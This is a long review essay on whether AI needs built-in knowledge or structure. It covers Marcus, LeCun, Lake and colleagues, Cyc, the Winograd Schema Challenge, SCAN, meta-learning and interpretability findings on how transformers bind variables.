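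Some advocates of deep learning reply that evolution is a long period of learning, and that training on huge datasets could substitute for it. Marcus objects that this stretches the word "learning" to cover every position in the debate. He is right about the word's meaning, but his objection leaves open whether long training could produce what evolution produced.

### LeCun's answer

When the moderator, the philosopher David Chalmers, asked about the list, LeCun answered that none of the ten items needed to be innate. By Marcus's account, LeCun did not suggest any others. Their disagreement was more specific than most arguments about innateness, which are usually too vague to settle, because it concerned ten named items. LeCun's answer implied that systems could acquire all ten, while Marcus's position implied that systems without this built-in machinery would fall short, although he called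 the list preliminary and did not say that each item was indispensable.

Translational invariance was an awkward item for LeCun because he was famous for building it into neural networks. His convolutional networks apply the same small filter at every position in an image, so a network that can detect a feature in one corner can detect it anywhere. In 1989 he wrote that generalisation improves as designers build in more knowledge of the task.

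LeCun explained his position in February 2018, in a discussion at Stanford with the computational linguist Christopher Manning. Abigail See (2018), who moderated, reports in *deep learning structure and innate priors* that Manning called built-in structure a "necessary good", which lets systems learn more from less data, while LeCun called it a "necessary evil". LeCun thought any built-in assumption would be wrong for some of the data. He said a network without convolution would work just as well but take longer to train. He also thought the brain learns to detect edges without any innate convolutional structure. He wanted systems to learn by constantly predicting "everything from everything", without labels or a set task. Developers later trained language models in much this way, though at first mostly on text.

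LeCun's position was therefore compatible with convolution being useful. It was also compatible with the failings of the networks of 2018, because his prediction was about what learning could eventually do. According to See, both speakers saw much left to do on memory, planning, world knowledge and multi-step reasoning, and both welcomed research that tackled these problems through network design.

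### Marcus's doubts about his own list

Marcus soon thought the list was too short. He called leaving out time a "glaring omission", and added that the ability to infer other people's intentions perhaps belonged on it too. Other psychologists had proposed much longer lists for human beings. Steven Pinker's included intuitive biology, fear, justice and kinship, some of which an artificial mind could presumably do without.

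Marcus was confident that DeepMind's game-playing programs contained more human design than the company had suggested, and that they would have done worse without it. He thought the case for building in more was weaker, because nobody had systematically tested which kinds of innate knowledge help across many problems. He called it an "open empirical question" whether general intelligence in machines requires anything like what humans are born with.

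Science's *How researchers are teaching AI to learn like a child* (2018) quotes Marcus as blaming the resistance to built-in instincts on "a form of physics envy", a belief that simpler is better. But some researchers who liked his idea did not know how to carry it out. In a passage from the article reproduced on Deric Bownds's blog (2018), Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI says he would love to build on the brain's innate structure, but that nobody understands how the brain handles language, reasoning and knowledge.

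### Four steps to robust AI

Two years later, in *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) aimed for "robust" AI, a more modest target than general intelligence. Such AI would apply its knowledge as flexibly and reliably as an ordinary adult does. His main example of a system that fell short was GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. Given a text in which six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join, GPT-2 gave the number of frogs as seventeen. Given one in which someone had left clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet picked them up, it placed the clothes "at my mom's house". Its answers were of the right kind, a number and a place, but they did not fit the stories. Marcus argued that GPT-2 had no internal record of the situation to update as the story went on.

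He proposed four steps:

1. **Hybrid architecture.** Engineers should combine neural networks with symbol manipulation, which means variables, values bound to them and operations that work for every value. Marcus had found that a simple network trained to copy even binary numbers failed to copy odd ones.
2. **Large-scale knowledge.** Much of this should be abstract and causal, such as the knowledge that liquid usually escapes from a broken bottle. A system should be able to work out from general facts about liquids and containers that water leaves a closed kettle only by the spout.
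3. **Reasoning.** A system should draw conclusions from general truths instead of memorising cases or interpolating between them. Someone who knows that all humans are mortal need not learn it again for Plato.
4. **Cognitive models.** These are running records of particular situations, including who and what is present, their properties and how they change. If someone puts two books on an empty shelf and then adds another, the listener's model should contain three.

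Marcus expected a system to learn most of its knowledge, since nobody is born knowing that lighters start fires. But he wanted it to start with frameworks for time, space and causality, arguing that the more a learner knows at the outset, the fewer possibilities it has to search. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, took a middle position when the two debated in December 2019. He accepted convolution as a built-in assumption because it took only "three lines of code", but worried about adding much more. Marcus thought researchers should look for whatever starting point made later learning most effective, rather than try to minimise the amount of code.

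His strongest claim was that systems will "forever resemble GPT-2" unless they represent and reason over detailed, structured internal models of the world. Without such models, he argued, they would get some things right by correlation, but nobody could count on them when circumstances differed from their training data. He added that waiting for cognitive models and reasoning to emerge from ever larger bodies of text was "like waiting for a miracle".

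In support, Marcus cited Meena, a new Google chatbot trained on almost ten times as much text as GPT-2. In one conversation, Meena named the same band as its favourite and its least favourite. The example shows that training on more text had not eliminated inconsistency by early 2020. It is weak evidence that this would be true "forever", because it compares just two systems and we can infer little from them about much larger ones.

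### Ingredients of human-like learning

Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman released *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* as a preprint in 2016 and published it in a journal in 2017. They contrasted pattern recognition, which aims at prediction, with building models that explain what happens and support planning. They argued that people build such models with the help of six ingredients.

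Two of these capacities are present early in infancy. Intuitive physics includes expecting objects to persist, move along smooth paths and not pass through one another, which babies do by two months or earlier. Intuitive psychology is understanding that others have goals and pursue them efficiently. For example, blocking someone's way to a box normally looks like hindering, but it is helping if the box contains something harmful that the person does not know about. A system that relied on visual cues would need a new rule for every such variation.

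Three more ingredients make learning fast. Compositionality means building new concepts from familiar parts, such as seeing an unfamiliar vehicle as two wheels, a platform and handlebars. Causality means modelling the process that produced an observation, such as the pen strokes behind a written letter. Learning-to-learn means using earlier tasks to speed up later ones. The sixth ingredient, fast inference, is needed because rich models are slow to use. A mind can save time by learning to predict the results of its slower calculations, much as careful planning turns into habit.

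Lake and colleagues illustrated the gap between people and networks with Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DeepMind's game-playing network DQN practised for the equivalent of 924 hours but scored less than 10% of what a professional gamer achieved after about two hours of practice. Improved versions reached up to 96% of the gamer's score, but after two hours of practice one of them was barely better than random play. In an informal test, two of the researchers watched two minutes of expert play and matched the professional's average within about 20 minutes. Lake and colleagues also pointed out that a person can immediately adopt a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or only just beating a friend, whereas DQN would need retraining.

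Their other test was to recognise a new handwritten character after seeing it once. After training on five alphabets, the best neural networks were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 4% for people. The researchers' own program, which represents each character as a sequence of pen strokes, did as well as people. Part of the program's structure was built in by its designers, so its success suggests that the ingredients are useful, but not that learning could never supply them. Training on 30 alphabets narrowed the gap, reducing the networks' error rate to two or three times the human one.

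Critics of an early draft objected that the comparison was unfair because people come to a new game with years of experience. Lake and colleagues agreed, and said that this was their point. People never start from scratch, so a machine meant to learn like them needs an equally rich starting point, whether designed in or learned earlier. They did not claim that their list was complete, and it left out language, which they thought was built on the other abilities. They also said their argument was about AI inspired by human thinking and had little bearing on systems that work in other ways.

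They did have doubts about learning alone. They wrote that training a fixed network by gradually adjusting its weights might be unable to produce the ingredients "regardless of how much training data are available". Such training leaves the network's structure unchanged, whereas evolution had been able to vary the brain's structure. They thought the hope of succeeding with more data and computing power deserved further exploration, but were not sure it was realistic.

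### Which claims could a learning network refute?

These claims differ in strength, and different evidence would count against each.

| Strength | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Useful to build in | Frameworks for time, space and causality speed up learning (Marcus) | Systems with the frameworks learn no better than similar systems without them |
| Necessary, from whatever source | Human-like learning requires the six ingredients (Lake and colleagues) | A system learns as people do but lacks one of them |
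| Learning probably not enough | Adjusting the weights of a fixed network may never produce the ingredients (Lake and colleagues); cognitive models will not emerge from more text (Marcus) | A network acquires them through such training |
| Impossible otherwise | AI without structured internal models will keep GPT-2's faults (Marcus) | A system becomes reliable without such models |

A network that learned one of these capacities would directly refute only the doubts about learning. It would also support LeCun on the matching item of Marcus's ten, but not on the other nine. It would not refute the claim in the last row, which sounds the strongest, because that claim requires only that a system have internal models, wherever those models come from. If a network formed such models from text, Marcus would have been right that reliable AI needs them but wrong that waiting for them to emerge was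 hopeless.

Marcus anticipated a similar outcome for symbols. He wrote that if a successful network turned out to contain parts that correspond to variables, bindings and operations, it would be a victory for both symbol manipulation and neural networks, whatever the designers had intended. If none of its parts did, it would be a defeat for symbol manipulation. He was fair to set this test in advance, and it requires researchers to look inside the network. But he did not say how close the correspondence must be, and almost any capable network would pass a loose enough standard.

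The amount of training data also matters. A network that learned intuitive physics from far more data than any child receives would show that this ability doesn't have to be built in, but not that a machine could learn it from a child's experience, which is closer to what Lake and colleagues were asking for.

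## Did common sense have to be written down by hand?

People spent longer trying to build in common sense by hand than any other capacity on the lists. Common sense is the everyday knowledge that nearly all adults share and seldom state, such as the fact that a person cannot be in two places at once. In 1959 John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, proposed in *Programs with Common Sense* that a program could store such knowledge as statements in logic and deduce what to do. In his example, someone at a desk wants to get to the airport, and the program concludes that he should walk to his car and drive.

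The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called the idea half-baked. He objected that the conclusion did not follow, because it might be cheaper to call a taxi, or the traveller could cancel the flight. He was right about the logic, since everyday conclusions hold only if nothing unusual interferes, and anyone who writes common sense down has to allow for that.

### Cyc

Douglas Lenat began the largest such attempt, Cyc, in 1984. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) starts from two problems with expert systems, which are programs that apply specialists' rules. The programs were brittle in situations their builders had not foreseen, and they took a lot of work to build. Common sense was supposed to help with both. According to a history of the project by Yuxi Liu, quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Lenat predicted that once people had entered enough knowledge, Cyc would learn the rest by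 reading and doing its own experiments.

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, write that the staff found things to enter by reading ordinary text and asking what its writer had assumed readers knew. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", "its" refers to the horse, but if "roof" replaces "head", it refers to the barn. A reader must know that horses have heads and that barns have roofs but no heads. The staff stated each fact as generally as they could ("animals have heads") and added related ones, such as that two horses do not share a head.

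They wrote these facts in a logical language. In standard notation, the statement that people love their children is:

(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

This means whenever x is a person and y is x's child, x loves y. Lenat and Marcus show how a machine could use this rule to decide whether a person watching their daughter take her first step is smiling. The machine first assumes the person is not smiling, then combines statements two at a time. A daughter is a child, so the person loves her. A first step is an important achievement, and the person has seen it. People are happy when someone they love achieves something important, and they smile when they are happy. This contradicts the assumption, so the person is smiling, and the steps explain why.

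The result is a strong argument rather than a proof, because some parents do not love their children. Cyc treats almost all the statements it stores as true by default, collects arguments for and against each answer, and generally gives more weight to the more specific ones. If most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most residents of one town speak Basque, it concludes that a Spaniard from that town speaks Basque.

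Cyc's reasoning was slow, however. Its general theorem prover could in principle work on any statement in Cyc, but more than a million queries in a row timed out when they reached it, and the team eventually switched it off. By 2023 Cyc relied on over 1,100 special-purpose reasoners, including one for balancing chemical equations. People had therefore built in much of the reasoning as well as the knowledge.

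The work also took far longer than its leaders had hoped. Lenat and Guha (1990) argued in *CYC* that the project might finish within five years. Five years later, Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that it had taken a person-century of work and produced about 100,000 concepts and about a million hand-written axioms. By 2023 the total had reached 2,000 person-years and tens of millions of assertions. Liu's *Cyc* puts the cost at $200 million for 30 million rules, or about $7 a rule. Experiments with larger teams generally lowered total output.

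Cyc found commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how it spotted a possible case of insider dealing. Cyc inferred that two people knew each other because an organisational chart showed they had once sat next to each other. But Lenat and Marcus acknowledged that its knowledge was often not deep or broad enough, and that it understood English less well than a chatbot.

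### The Winograd schema challenge

The sentences about the horse and the barn resemble the pairs in the Winograd Schema Challenge, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2011. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) gives this example: "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Here "it" means the trophy, but if "small" replaces "big", "it" means the suitcase. To choose correctly, a person has to know that something won't fit if it is too big or its container is too small. The test uses one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, so a trick that ignores the changed word, such as always choosing the nearer noun, has only a 50% chance of working.

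The designers also tried to rule out word association. They rejected a sentence in which a racecar passed a school bus because it was going so "fast". Their objection was that "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. They argued that in other pairs the two alternative words appear in much the same contexts, yet swapping them changes the answer. They called the test "Google-proof" and thought it "wildly implausible" that statistical properties of the changed word could determine who feared or advocated violence in the sentence about the demonstrators.

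Hand-written knowledge did badly on the test. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, report that six systems entered the only contest, held in 2016, which used 60 similar pronoun problems from ordinary text. The best, a neural network, scored 58%. Most of the others contained knowledge their developers had chosen to fit the published examples, and did no better than chance on new ones. Another symbolic program could reason well enough but depended on people to translate English into logic. It solved 84% of the original sentences when people did this and supplied the background knowledge, but under 50% when software did the translating.

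Language models soon did much better:

| System | Year | Extra training on related problems | Original 273 sentences | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based system with web searches | 2018 | None | 57.1% | – |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | None | 70.7% | – |
| BERT | 2019 (May) | Yes | 72.5% | – |
| RoBERTa | 2019 (November) | Yes | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | None | 88.3% | 77.7% |
| UNICORN | 2021 | Yes | – | 91.3% |

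People score between 90% and 96% in most studies of such problems. WinoGrande was meant to be a harder test. Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues paid online workers to write about 44,000 problems, then used an algorithm to discard those that simple classifiers could answer from a language model's internal representations. This left 12,282 problems. Models soon did well on the new set, and it also had faults. The algorithm often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other, which took away the protection that pairs provide. One remaining problem includes the phrase "square tablecloths", and the reader must then decide whether the tables or the tablecloths were square.

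Some of the original sentences also had shortcuts. Paul Trichelair and colleagues found that word association is enough to solve 37 of the 273. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. The word "repaired" suggests the roof, because roofs are repaired more often than trees. But these 37 sentences cannot explain the high scores. A system that got all of them right and guessed the rest would average 57%. Even if RoBERTa got all 37 right, it still solved 89% of the others.

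Yanai Elazar and colleagues objected more broadly that lax scoring, remaining clues in the sentences, and knowledge leaking in from training data had inflated the scores, which dropped significantly when they corrected for these. Kocijan and colleagues point out that this objection concerned models trained specially for the task, which GPT-3 was not. But GPT-3 could have seen the sentences themselves, because they had been on the web for years. There was also evidence that models that gave the right answer often could not pick out the right explanation for it.

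Kocijan's group, which included Marcus and two of the test's designers, accepted that they had been wrong to assume that a machine must resolve pronouns as people do. But they added that success on the test was "not even guaranteed to be progress" towards reliable common sense. That is too dismissive. The test's sentences cover subjects from stacked sacks of flour to ungrateful students, and a system that had learned nothing about such things, and had not seen the answers, should have scored close to 50% on the non-leaky items.

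### Marcus's questions for GPT-2

In early 2020 Marcus collected failures from GPT-2, and he and others later put some of the same questions to newer models. One question was where clothes left at the dry cleaner's were. GPT-2 answered "my mom's house". Later that year GPT-3 replied, "I have a lot of clothes." In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander, in *My Bet*, tried an updated GPT-3, which answered that the clothes were at the dry cleaner's.

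Alexander did not repeat the question about frogs on a log, which GPT-2 had answered with "seventeen", or the one about a broken glass bottle of water, where GPT-2 had written that the water "will probably roll". He did retest similar ones:

| Question | GPT-2 | Updated GPT-3, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Two trophies on a table, then one more | Five | Three |
| What remains after a water bottle breaks and all the water comes out | "6-8 drops of beer" | About a third of a litre of water |
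| Where keys are after someone leaves them in a pub and goes home | "on that old genie in a little tower" | In the speaker's purse |

By Alexander's count, the updated model correctly answered five to seven of the nine questions GPT-2 had failed, and four and a half of the six the original GPT-3 had failed. He also tried similar questions to check that OpenAI had not simply added the answers. Rewording a question could turn a failure into a success. When he asked directly where the keys were, instead of letting the model continue a story, it placed them on the table in the bar. In 2023 GPT-4 answered all 15 questions correctly, though by then the questions and commentary on them had been online for some time.

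In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), Marcus conceded that Alexander's argument was true but limited. He offered to bet that he and Ernest Davis could still find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander declined in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* because he expected Marcus and Davis to succeed. Both agreed that known failures would disappear and that critics would find others. A list of old failures is therefore a poor guide to what language models will never do, and testing how reliable they have become requires new questions.

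### Everyday reasoning in 2026

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 such questions. One asks whether to walk or drive to return a hired car to an agency across the street. The answer is to drive, because the car has to get there too, although walking is the usual advice for a short distance. The best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6 with extra time to reason, was right 80.3% of the time, compared with 70.7% for GPT-5.4 and 39.7% for the older GPT-4o. Questions like the hired-car one were among the hardest. GPT-4o and its smaller version got none of them right, and the other six models averaged 53%.

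The models were also inconsistent. Opus 4.6 got 74% of the questions right on every attempt, and on average the share of questions a model always got right was about 10 percentage points below its accuracy. The true inconsistency may be greater, because it is easier to be right three times in a row than ten. Tang describes ten attempts at each question but reports 300 responses per model, which would be three attempts per question.

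Translating the questions into Chinese lowered average accuracy by only 2.6 points, so English wording was not the main cause of the failures. Some failures may be due to faulty questions. No model ever solved three of the questions, so those three may be faulty, and Tang did not formally test people. Developers have since released stronger models.

Extra reasoning raised accuracy by only about 3 points and made some kinds of question harder. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (October 2026) found a similar problem in reasoning models, language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They often did worse where everyday reasoning departs from formal logic. For example, in logic "some students passed" is true even if all of them did, but most listeners would take it to mean that some failed. Some ordinary language models, when asked to reason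 step by step, did better than comparable reasoning models, and extra instructions gave only limited control.

High scores on the older tests are weak evidence of common sense in general. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that models often choose the same answer on HellaSwag even when the text before it is irrelevant. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) compared the scores of 23 models on four common-sense tests with their performance on eight practical tasks that require social, physical or similar reasoning. The scores consistently predicted performance on only a few of the tasks, and scores on revised versions of the tests were no better at predicting it.

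### What Cyc had that language models lacked

Lenat and Marcus finished their paper shortly before Lenat's death in 2023. They listed 16 things that a trustworthy general AI should be able to do, including explain its answers, revise its beliefs, weigh arguments for and against, and know the limits of its own knowledge. They argued that language models struggled with most of them. ChatGPT had produced a convincing but fake reference to a medical article. It had also answered that Romeo kills himself in *Romeo and Juliet*, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. Cyc, by contrast, could show every step of an argument and the source of every fact in it.

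Later evidence supports them on explanation and consistency. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 did not match what Anthropic's researchers saw it do, so a model's explanation, unlike Cyc's, is not a record of its reasoning. *BrainBench* found that models could answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. But it tested judgement rather than recall, so it does not measure how often current models invent facts.

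Cyc's conclusions could be false even when it recorded every step of its reasoning. It often produced arguments a hundred steps long from rules that hold only by default. If each step were 99% reliable and the errors independent, the chance that all hundred steps were correct would be only 37%. The record lets a person find the faulty step, which is an advantage in medicine, for example, but it doesn't show how often Cyc was wrong.

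Lenat and Marcus wanted Cyc to check a language model's claims and the model to translate English into Cyc's language. When Cyc's team asked GPT-3 to translate a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date, the result looked almost right, but it represented the date, not the person, as touching the object. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) agrees that language models remain untrustworthy, but turns to a different symbolic reasoner, noting that Cyc is proprietary and complex.

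### Broad but unreliable

Broad common sense arose in general training. Lenat's best argument for writing it down was that people rarely state the obvious. For example, a web search for whether people believe that cats can breathe finds plenty about related questions but not that one. Yet text contains indirect evidence of what its writers take for granted, and Cyc's staff found much of their material that way. Language models learn from the same kind of evidence, and GPT-3 could resolve most of the Winograd sentences without training aimed at them.

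Models were still not very reliable in the 2026 tests, although they had improved a great deal since GPT-4o. Their weak reliability would strengthen the case for hand-written knowledge if Cyc, or a hybrid system containing it, did better on the same questions. But Liu found no evidence of general intelligence in Cyc after 40 years of work, and said its developers' secrecy had made the problem worse.

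## Did symbols, variables and grammar have to be built in?

Cyc's staff wrote rules with variables, so a single rule about parents covered every parent. Many critics of neural networks thought that networks lacked this ability to apply a rule to anything that fits it, and that it mattered more than any store of facts. The ability depends on variable binding, a temporary link between a role and whatever fills it, as in x = 5. This ability makes possible compositional generalisation, the correct handling of new combinations of familiar parts. The case against networks rested on a philosophical argument from 1988 and some small experiments.

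### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued in four steps:

1. **Thought is systematic.** Nobody can think that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John. Someone who had learned English from a phrase book might know one sentence without the other, but no native speaker is like that. Animals are probably systematic too. If one can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, it can presumably learn the reverse.
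2. **Symbol structures explain why.** If both thoughts consist of the same parts in different roles, and each part means the same in either role, then whoever can form one can form the other.
3. **Networks without such structures leave it unexplained.** A network might have one unit for "John as lover" and another for "John as loved". Nothing connects the two units, so the network could easily have one and lack the other.
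4. **Networks with such structures are no alternative.** They merely implement a symbol system, much as molecules make up rocks without replacing geology.

The philosopher Brian McLaughlin later described this as a dilemma in *Systematicity redux*: connectionism either fails to explain systematicity or explains it by implementing the symbolic architecture it was supposed to replace.

Fodor and Pylyshyn chose not to rely on the older argument that people can understand an unlimited number of sentences. Connectionists could deny this, since people get lost in sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Systematicity was harder to deny, although some critics replied that people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn supposed.

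The argument supports the claim that a mind needs structured symbols, but not the claim that somebody must build them in. Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote that their preferred architecture was neutral on what is innate, so a network that learned to use symbols would have fit their view. Their dilemma also leaves out networks whose internal structure is only approximately symbolic, a possibility that later became important.

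### Copying odd numbers

In Marcus's simplest example, a network must return whatever binary number it receives. It is trained only on even numbers, such as 0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100. People quickly see the rule f(x) = x and apply it to 1111. The network is a multilayer perceptron, in which signals pass from input units through one or more hidden layers to output units, with one input unit and one output unit for each digit. The trained network correctly copies new even numbers such as 1110, but it turns 1111 into 1110 and 0011 into 0010.

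The reason lies in how training changes the weights. In the standard method, the change in the weight from unit i to unit j is

Δw = −η δⱼ xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the activity of the sending unit, δⱼ measures how the receiving unit's input affects the error, and η is a small constant. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the last input unit has an activity of 0 in every training example. Its weights therefore never change, and the network never learns what to do with a 1 in that position. The correct value for the last output unit is also 0 in every example, so training pushes that unit towards 0 whatever the input. The other output units learn to copy, but each has its own weights, so the last one cannot use what they have learned. Marcus found that adding hidden layers, or more units to them, made no difference.

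The network's answer is consistent with its training data, because "the last digit is always 0" fits the examples as well as "copy every digit" does. The network differs from people in its inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner favour some generalisations over others. A network that used the same weights for every digit, as a convolutional network does, could copy the last digit too. Marcus acknowledged that such a fix was easy for this one problem, and that results depend heavily on how the designers represent the input. He thought the general problem of going beyond the training examples remained.

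### Teaching a network to jump

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested the same weakness in more capable networks. Their test, SCAN, has 20,910 commands made from 13 words, and the network must translate each into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP. Lake and Baroni tried 180 versions of recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and were then standard in machine translation.

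| Training commands | Test commands | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Those needing up to 22 actions | Those needing 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" only by itself, and the other actions in all combinations | Combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| "Jump" only by itself, and the other actions in all combinations | Combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |

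The networks were good at recombining parts they had often seen combined. One network trained on only 4% of the commands got about 93% of the rest right. But after seeing "run", "run twice" and "jump", almost none could carry out "jump twice". "Turn left" was much easier because the networks had seen its action, LTURN, in many sequences for other commands, such as "walk left".

A network could score well overall and still fail in odd places. One that did well on "turn left" correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". Training a network on some combinations with "jump" raised its accuracy on the others only gradually, to 38.3% after 8 examples, 77.8% after 16 and 88.4% after 32. Someone who understood that "x twice" means doing x and then x again would need no such examples.

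A small translation test gave a similar result. A network learned from many repetitions that "I am daxy" is "je suis daxiste" in French, but it correctly translated only one of eight new sentences with "daxy". It got all eight right with "tired", which it had seen in 80 different constructions.

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) replied that success on SCAN does not necessarily require strong generalisation. This makes a high score less impressive but does not explain away the failures. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks did better on SCAN, but their errors were still unsystematic, which suggests they had not fully mastered any of the rules.

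The two main remedies Lake and Baroni suggested were to add more structure to the network and to give it practice at generalising. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) tried the first, with a network that handles a command's structure separately from the meanings of its words. It did substantially better than other recurrent networks, which supported the critics, because people had designed the separation.

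### Practice instead of new parts

Ordinary training teaches a network a single task from many examples, whereas meta-learning trains it on many small tasks, each with a few study examples and some test questions. Training adjusts the weights so that the network uses the study examples to answer the questions. If the tasks differ enough, memorising answers doesn't help, and the network has to learn how to generalise.

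*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with pictures of objects. If objects in the same category always share a shape in the practice tasks, the network learns to group new objects by shape, and if they share a colour, it learns to group them by colour. Neither preference is built into the network, but people determine which one it learns by choosing the practice tasks.

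In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) applied the method to invented languages. Some words stood for coloured circles and others for operations on them, such as repeating a colour three times. People and a small transformer each saw a few examples and then had to interpret new phrases. The meanings of the words changed from one practice task to the next, so the network could not simply memorise them.

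In an NYU news release, Devitt reports that the network did as well as people, and sometimes better, and that both did better than GPT-4. The network also made mistakes like those people made. Of the seven models Lake and Baroni compared, only this one was both as systematic and as flexible as people. The symbolic models were perfectly systematic but too rigid.

This answers the part of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument about behaviour with a standard network. The training was clearly targeted. People did not have to build symbolic rules into the network, but they used such rules to produce its training exercises.

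Language models get some similar practice from ordinary training, although no one planned it. A long text may introduce a new name, define a term or set a pattern, and the model must use that information to predict later words. Griffiths and colleagues note that this can be seen as a form of meta-learning. The result is in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its input without any change to its weights.

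### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

Analogies test whether a system can apply an abstract relation to new material. For example, if "p q r" becomes "p q s", then "r s t" should become "r s u", because the last letter moves forward by one. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did as well as or better than college students on several kinds of analogy.

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell suspected that the models were relying on familiarity with the usual alphabet, so they tested people and models on altered alphabets whose order they provided. If "b" and "u" change places, for instance, "r s t" should become "r s b", because "b" now follows "t". People still did well, but the scores of GPT-3 and GPT-4 fell sharply.

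Webb's group replied that the altered problems also require careful counting through an unfamiliar list, and that GPT-4 did as well as people when it could run code to do the counting. So the drop doesn't necessarily mean the model failed to identify the relation. But people didn't need that help, so GPT-4's unaided skill was narrower than theirs. These experiments tested models from 2023 or earlier and don't show how current ones would do.

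Griffiths and colleagues report a more general pattern in which the statistics of a model's training text interfere with systematic reasoning. They add that people have a similar weakness and, like language models, judge the logic of an argument partly by whether its conclusion is believable.

### How a transformer copies and binds

Transformers can do something that Marcus's perceptron cannot. Their attention heads, the parts that move information between positions in a text, can copy whatever is at a position without having learned about that particular item. The best-known example is the induction head, which Anthropic researchers described in 2021 and 2022. Suppose a text contains the made-up words "dax lug" and later "dax" again. Two heads in successive layers work together to predict "lug":

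1. At every position, the first head records which token came just before. The position of "lug" now carries the information that "dax" preceded it.
2. At the second "dax", the induction head searches for an earlier position whose record says "dax". It finds "lug".
3. The induction head copies "lug" to the output as its prediction.

These steps would work as well for any other pair of words, so the procedure resembles an operation on variables. A more elaborate circuit completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others suppress that name, and others copy the one that remains. As Griffiths and colleagues point out, such circuits are often brittle, and this one breaks when the wording changes slightly, which an engineer would not expect of a rule they had programmed.

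A model must also keep track of which facts belong together. If it reads that Alice lives in Paris and Bob lives in Tokyo, it must link each person to the right city. In 2023 Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found that language models mark a name and its attribute with matching internal tags. To answer where Alice lives, the model finds the city whose tag matches hers. When the researchers swapped the tags, the model's answers changed accordingly. This is variable binding in a fairly literal sense, and nobody had designed the tags.

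Yukang Yang, Webb and colleagues found a more abstract version in 2025. They gave a version of Meta's Llama 3 triples of meaningless tokens that followed a pattern such as ABA, in which the third repeats the first. The model then had to complete a triple of new tokens. Its attention heads did this in three stages:

1. Heads in early layers compare the tokens in each triple and represent them by their place in the pattern, as A or B, whatever the tokens are.
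2. Heads in middle layers apply the induction method to these abstract labels. Since the earlier triples ran A, B, A, they predict another A.
3. Heads in later layers look up which token A stands for in the new triple and output it.

Marcus had used almost the same task to argue that people manipulate symbols. In a 1999 experiment, he and his colleagues played seven-month-old babies sequences like "la ta ta" and found that the babies recognised the ABB pattern in new syllables. In 2020, Marcus still listed this among the most compelling evidence for symbol manipulation. The Llama result partly supports that interpretation, because the network solved the task with something like variables. But the network had learned them, so success on such a task does not show that variables are innate.

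### Roles and fillers in a list of numbers

Circuits like these show how a network solves a particular task. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) asked how networks represent structure more generally in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. A network represents everything as vectors (lists of numbers). If it represented a sentence by adding one vector for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same vector.

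Paul Smolensky, one of the paper's authors, had proposed a solution in 1990. Each word, or filler, has a vector f, and so does each role, such as subject or object, with a vector r. Multiplying every number in f by every number in r gives a grid of numbers that stands for that word in that role. The grids for all the words are then added together. In the simplest case, the grid has a row for each word and a column for each role. "Cats chase dogs" puts a 1 where "cats" meets "subject", and "dogs chase cats" puts it where "cats" meets "object". The version that McCoy and colleagues tested is

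E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here ⊗ is the multiplication just described, Σ adds up the pairs, and W and b rearrange the total into the network's own format.

Smolensky had suggested this as a way to design networks. The researchers in the new study tested whether ordinary networks learn it on their own. They fitted the equation to a network's internal vectors, replaced the vectors with the equation's output and checked whether the network still gave the right answers. The first test used ten small networks that had learned to reverse lists of letters. With the substitute vectors, even the worst case was correct 99.98% of the time when each letter's role was its position counted from both ends. An equation that ignored order did very badly.

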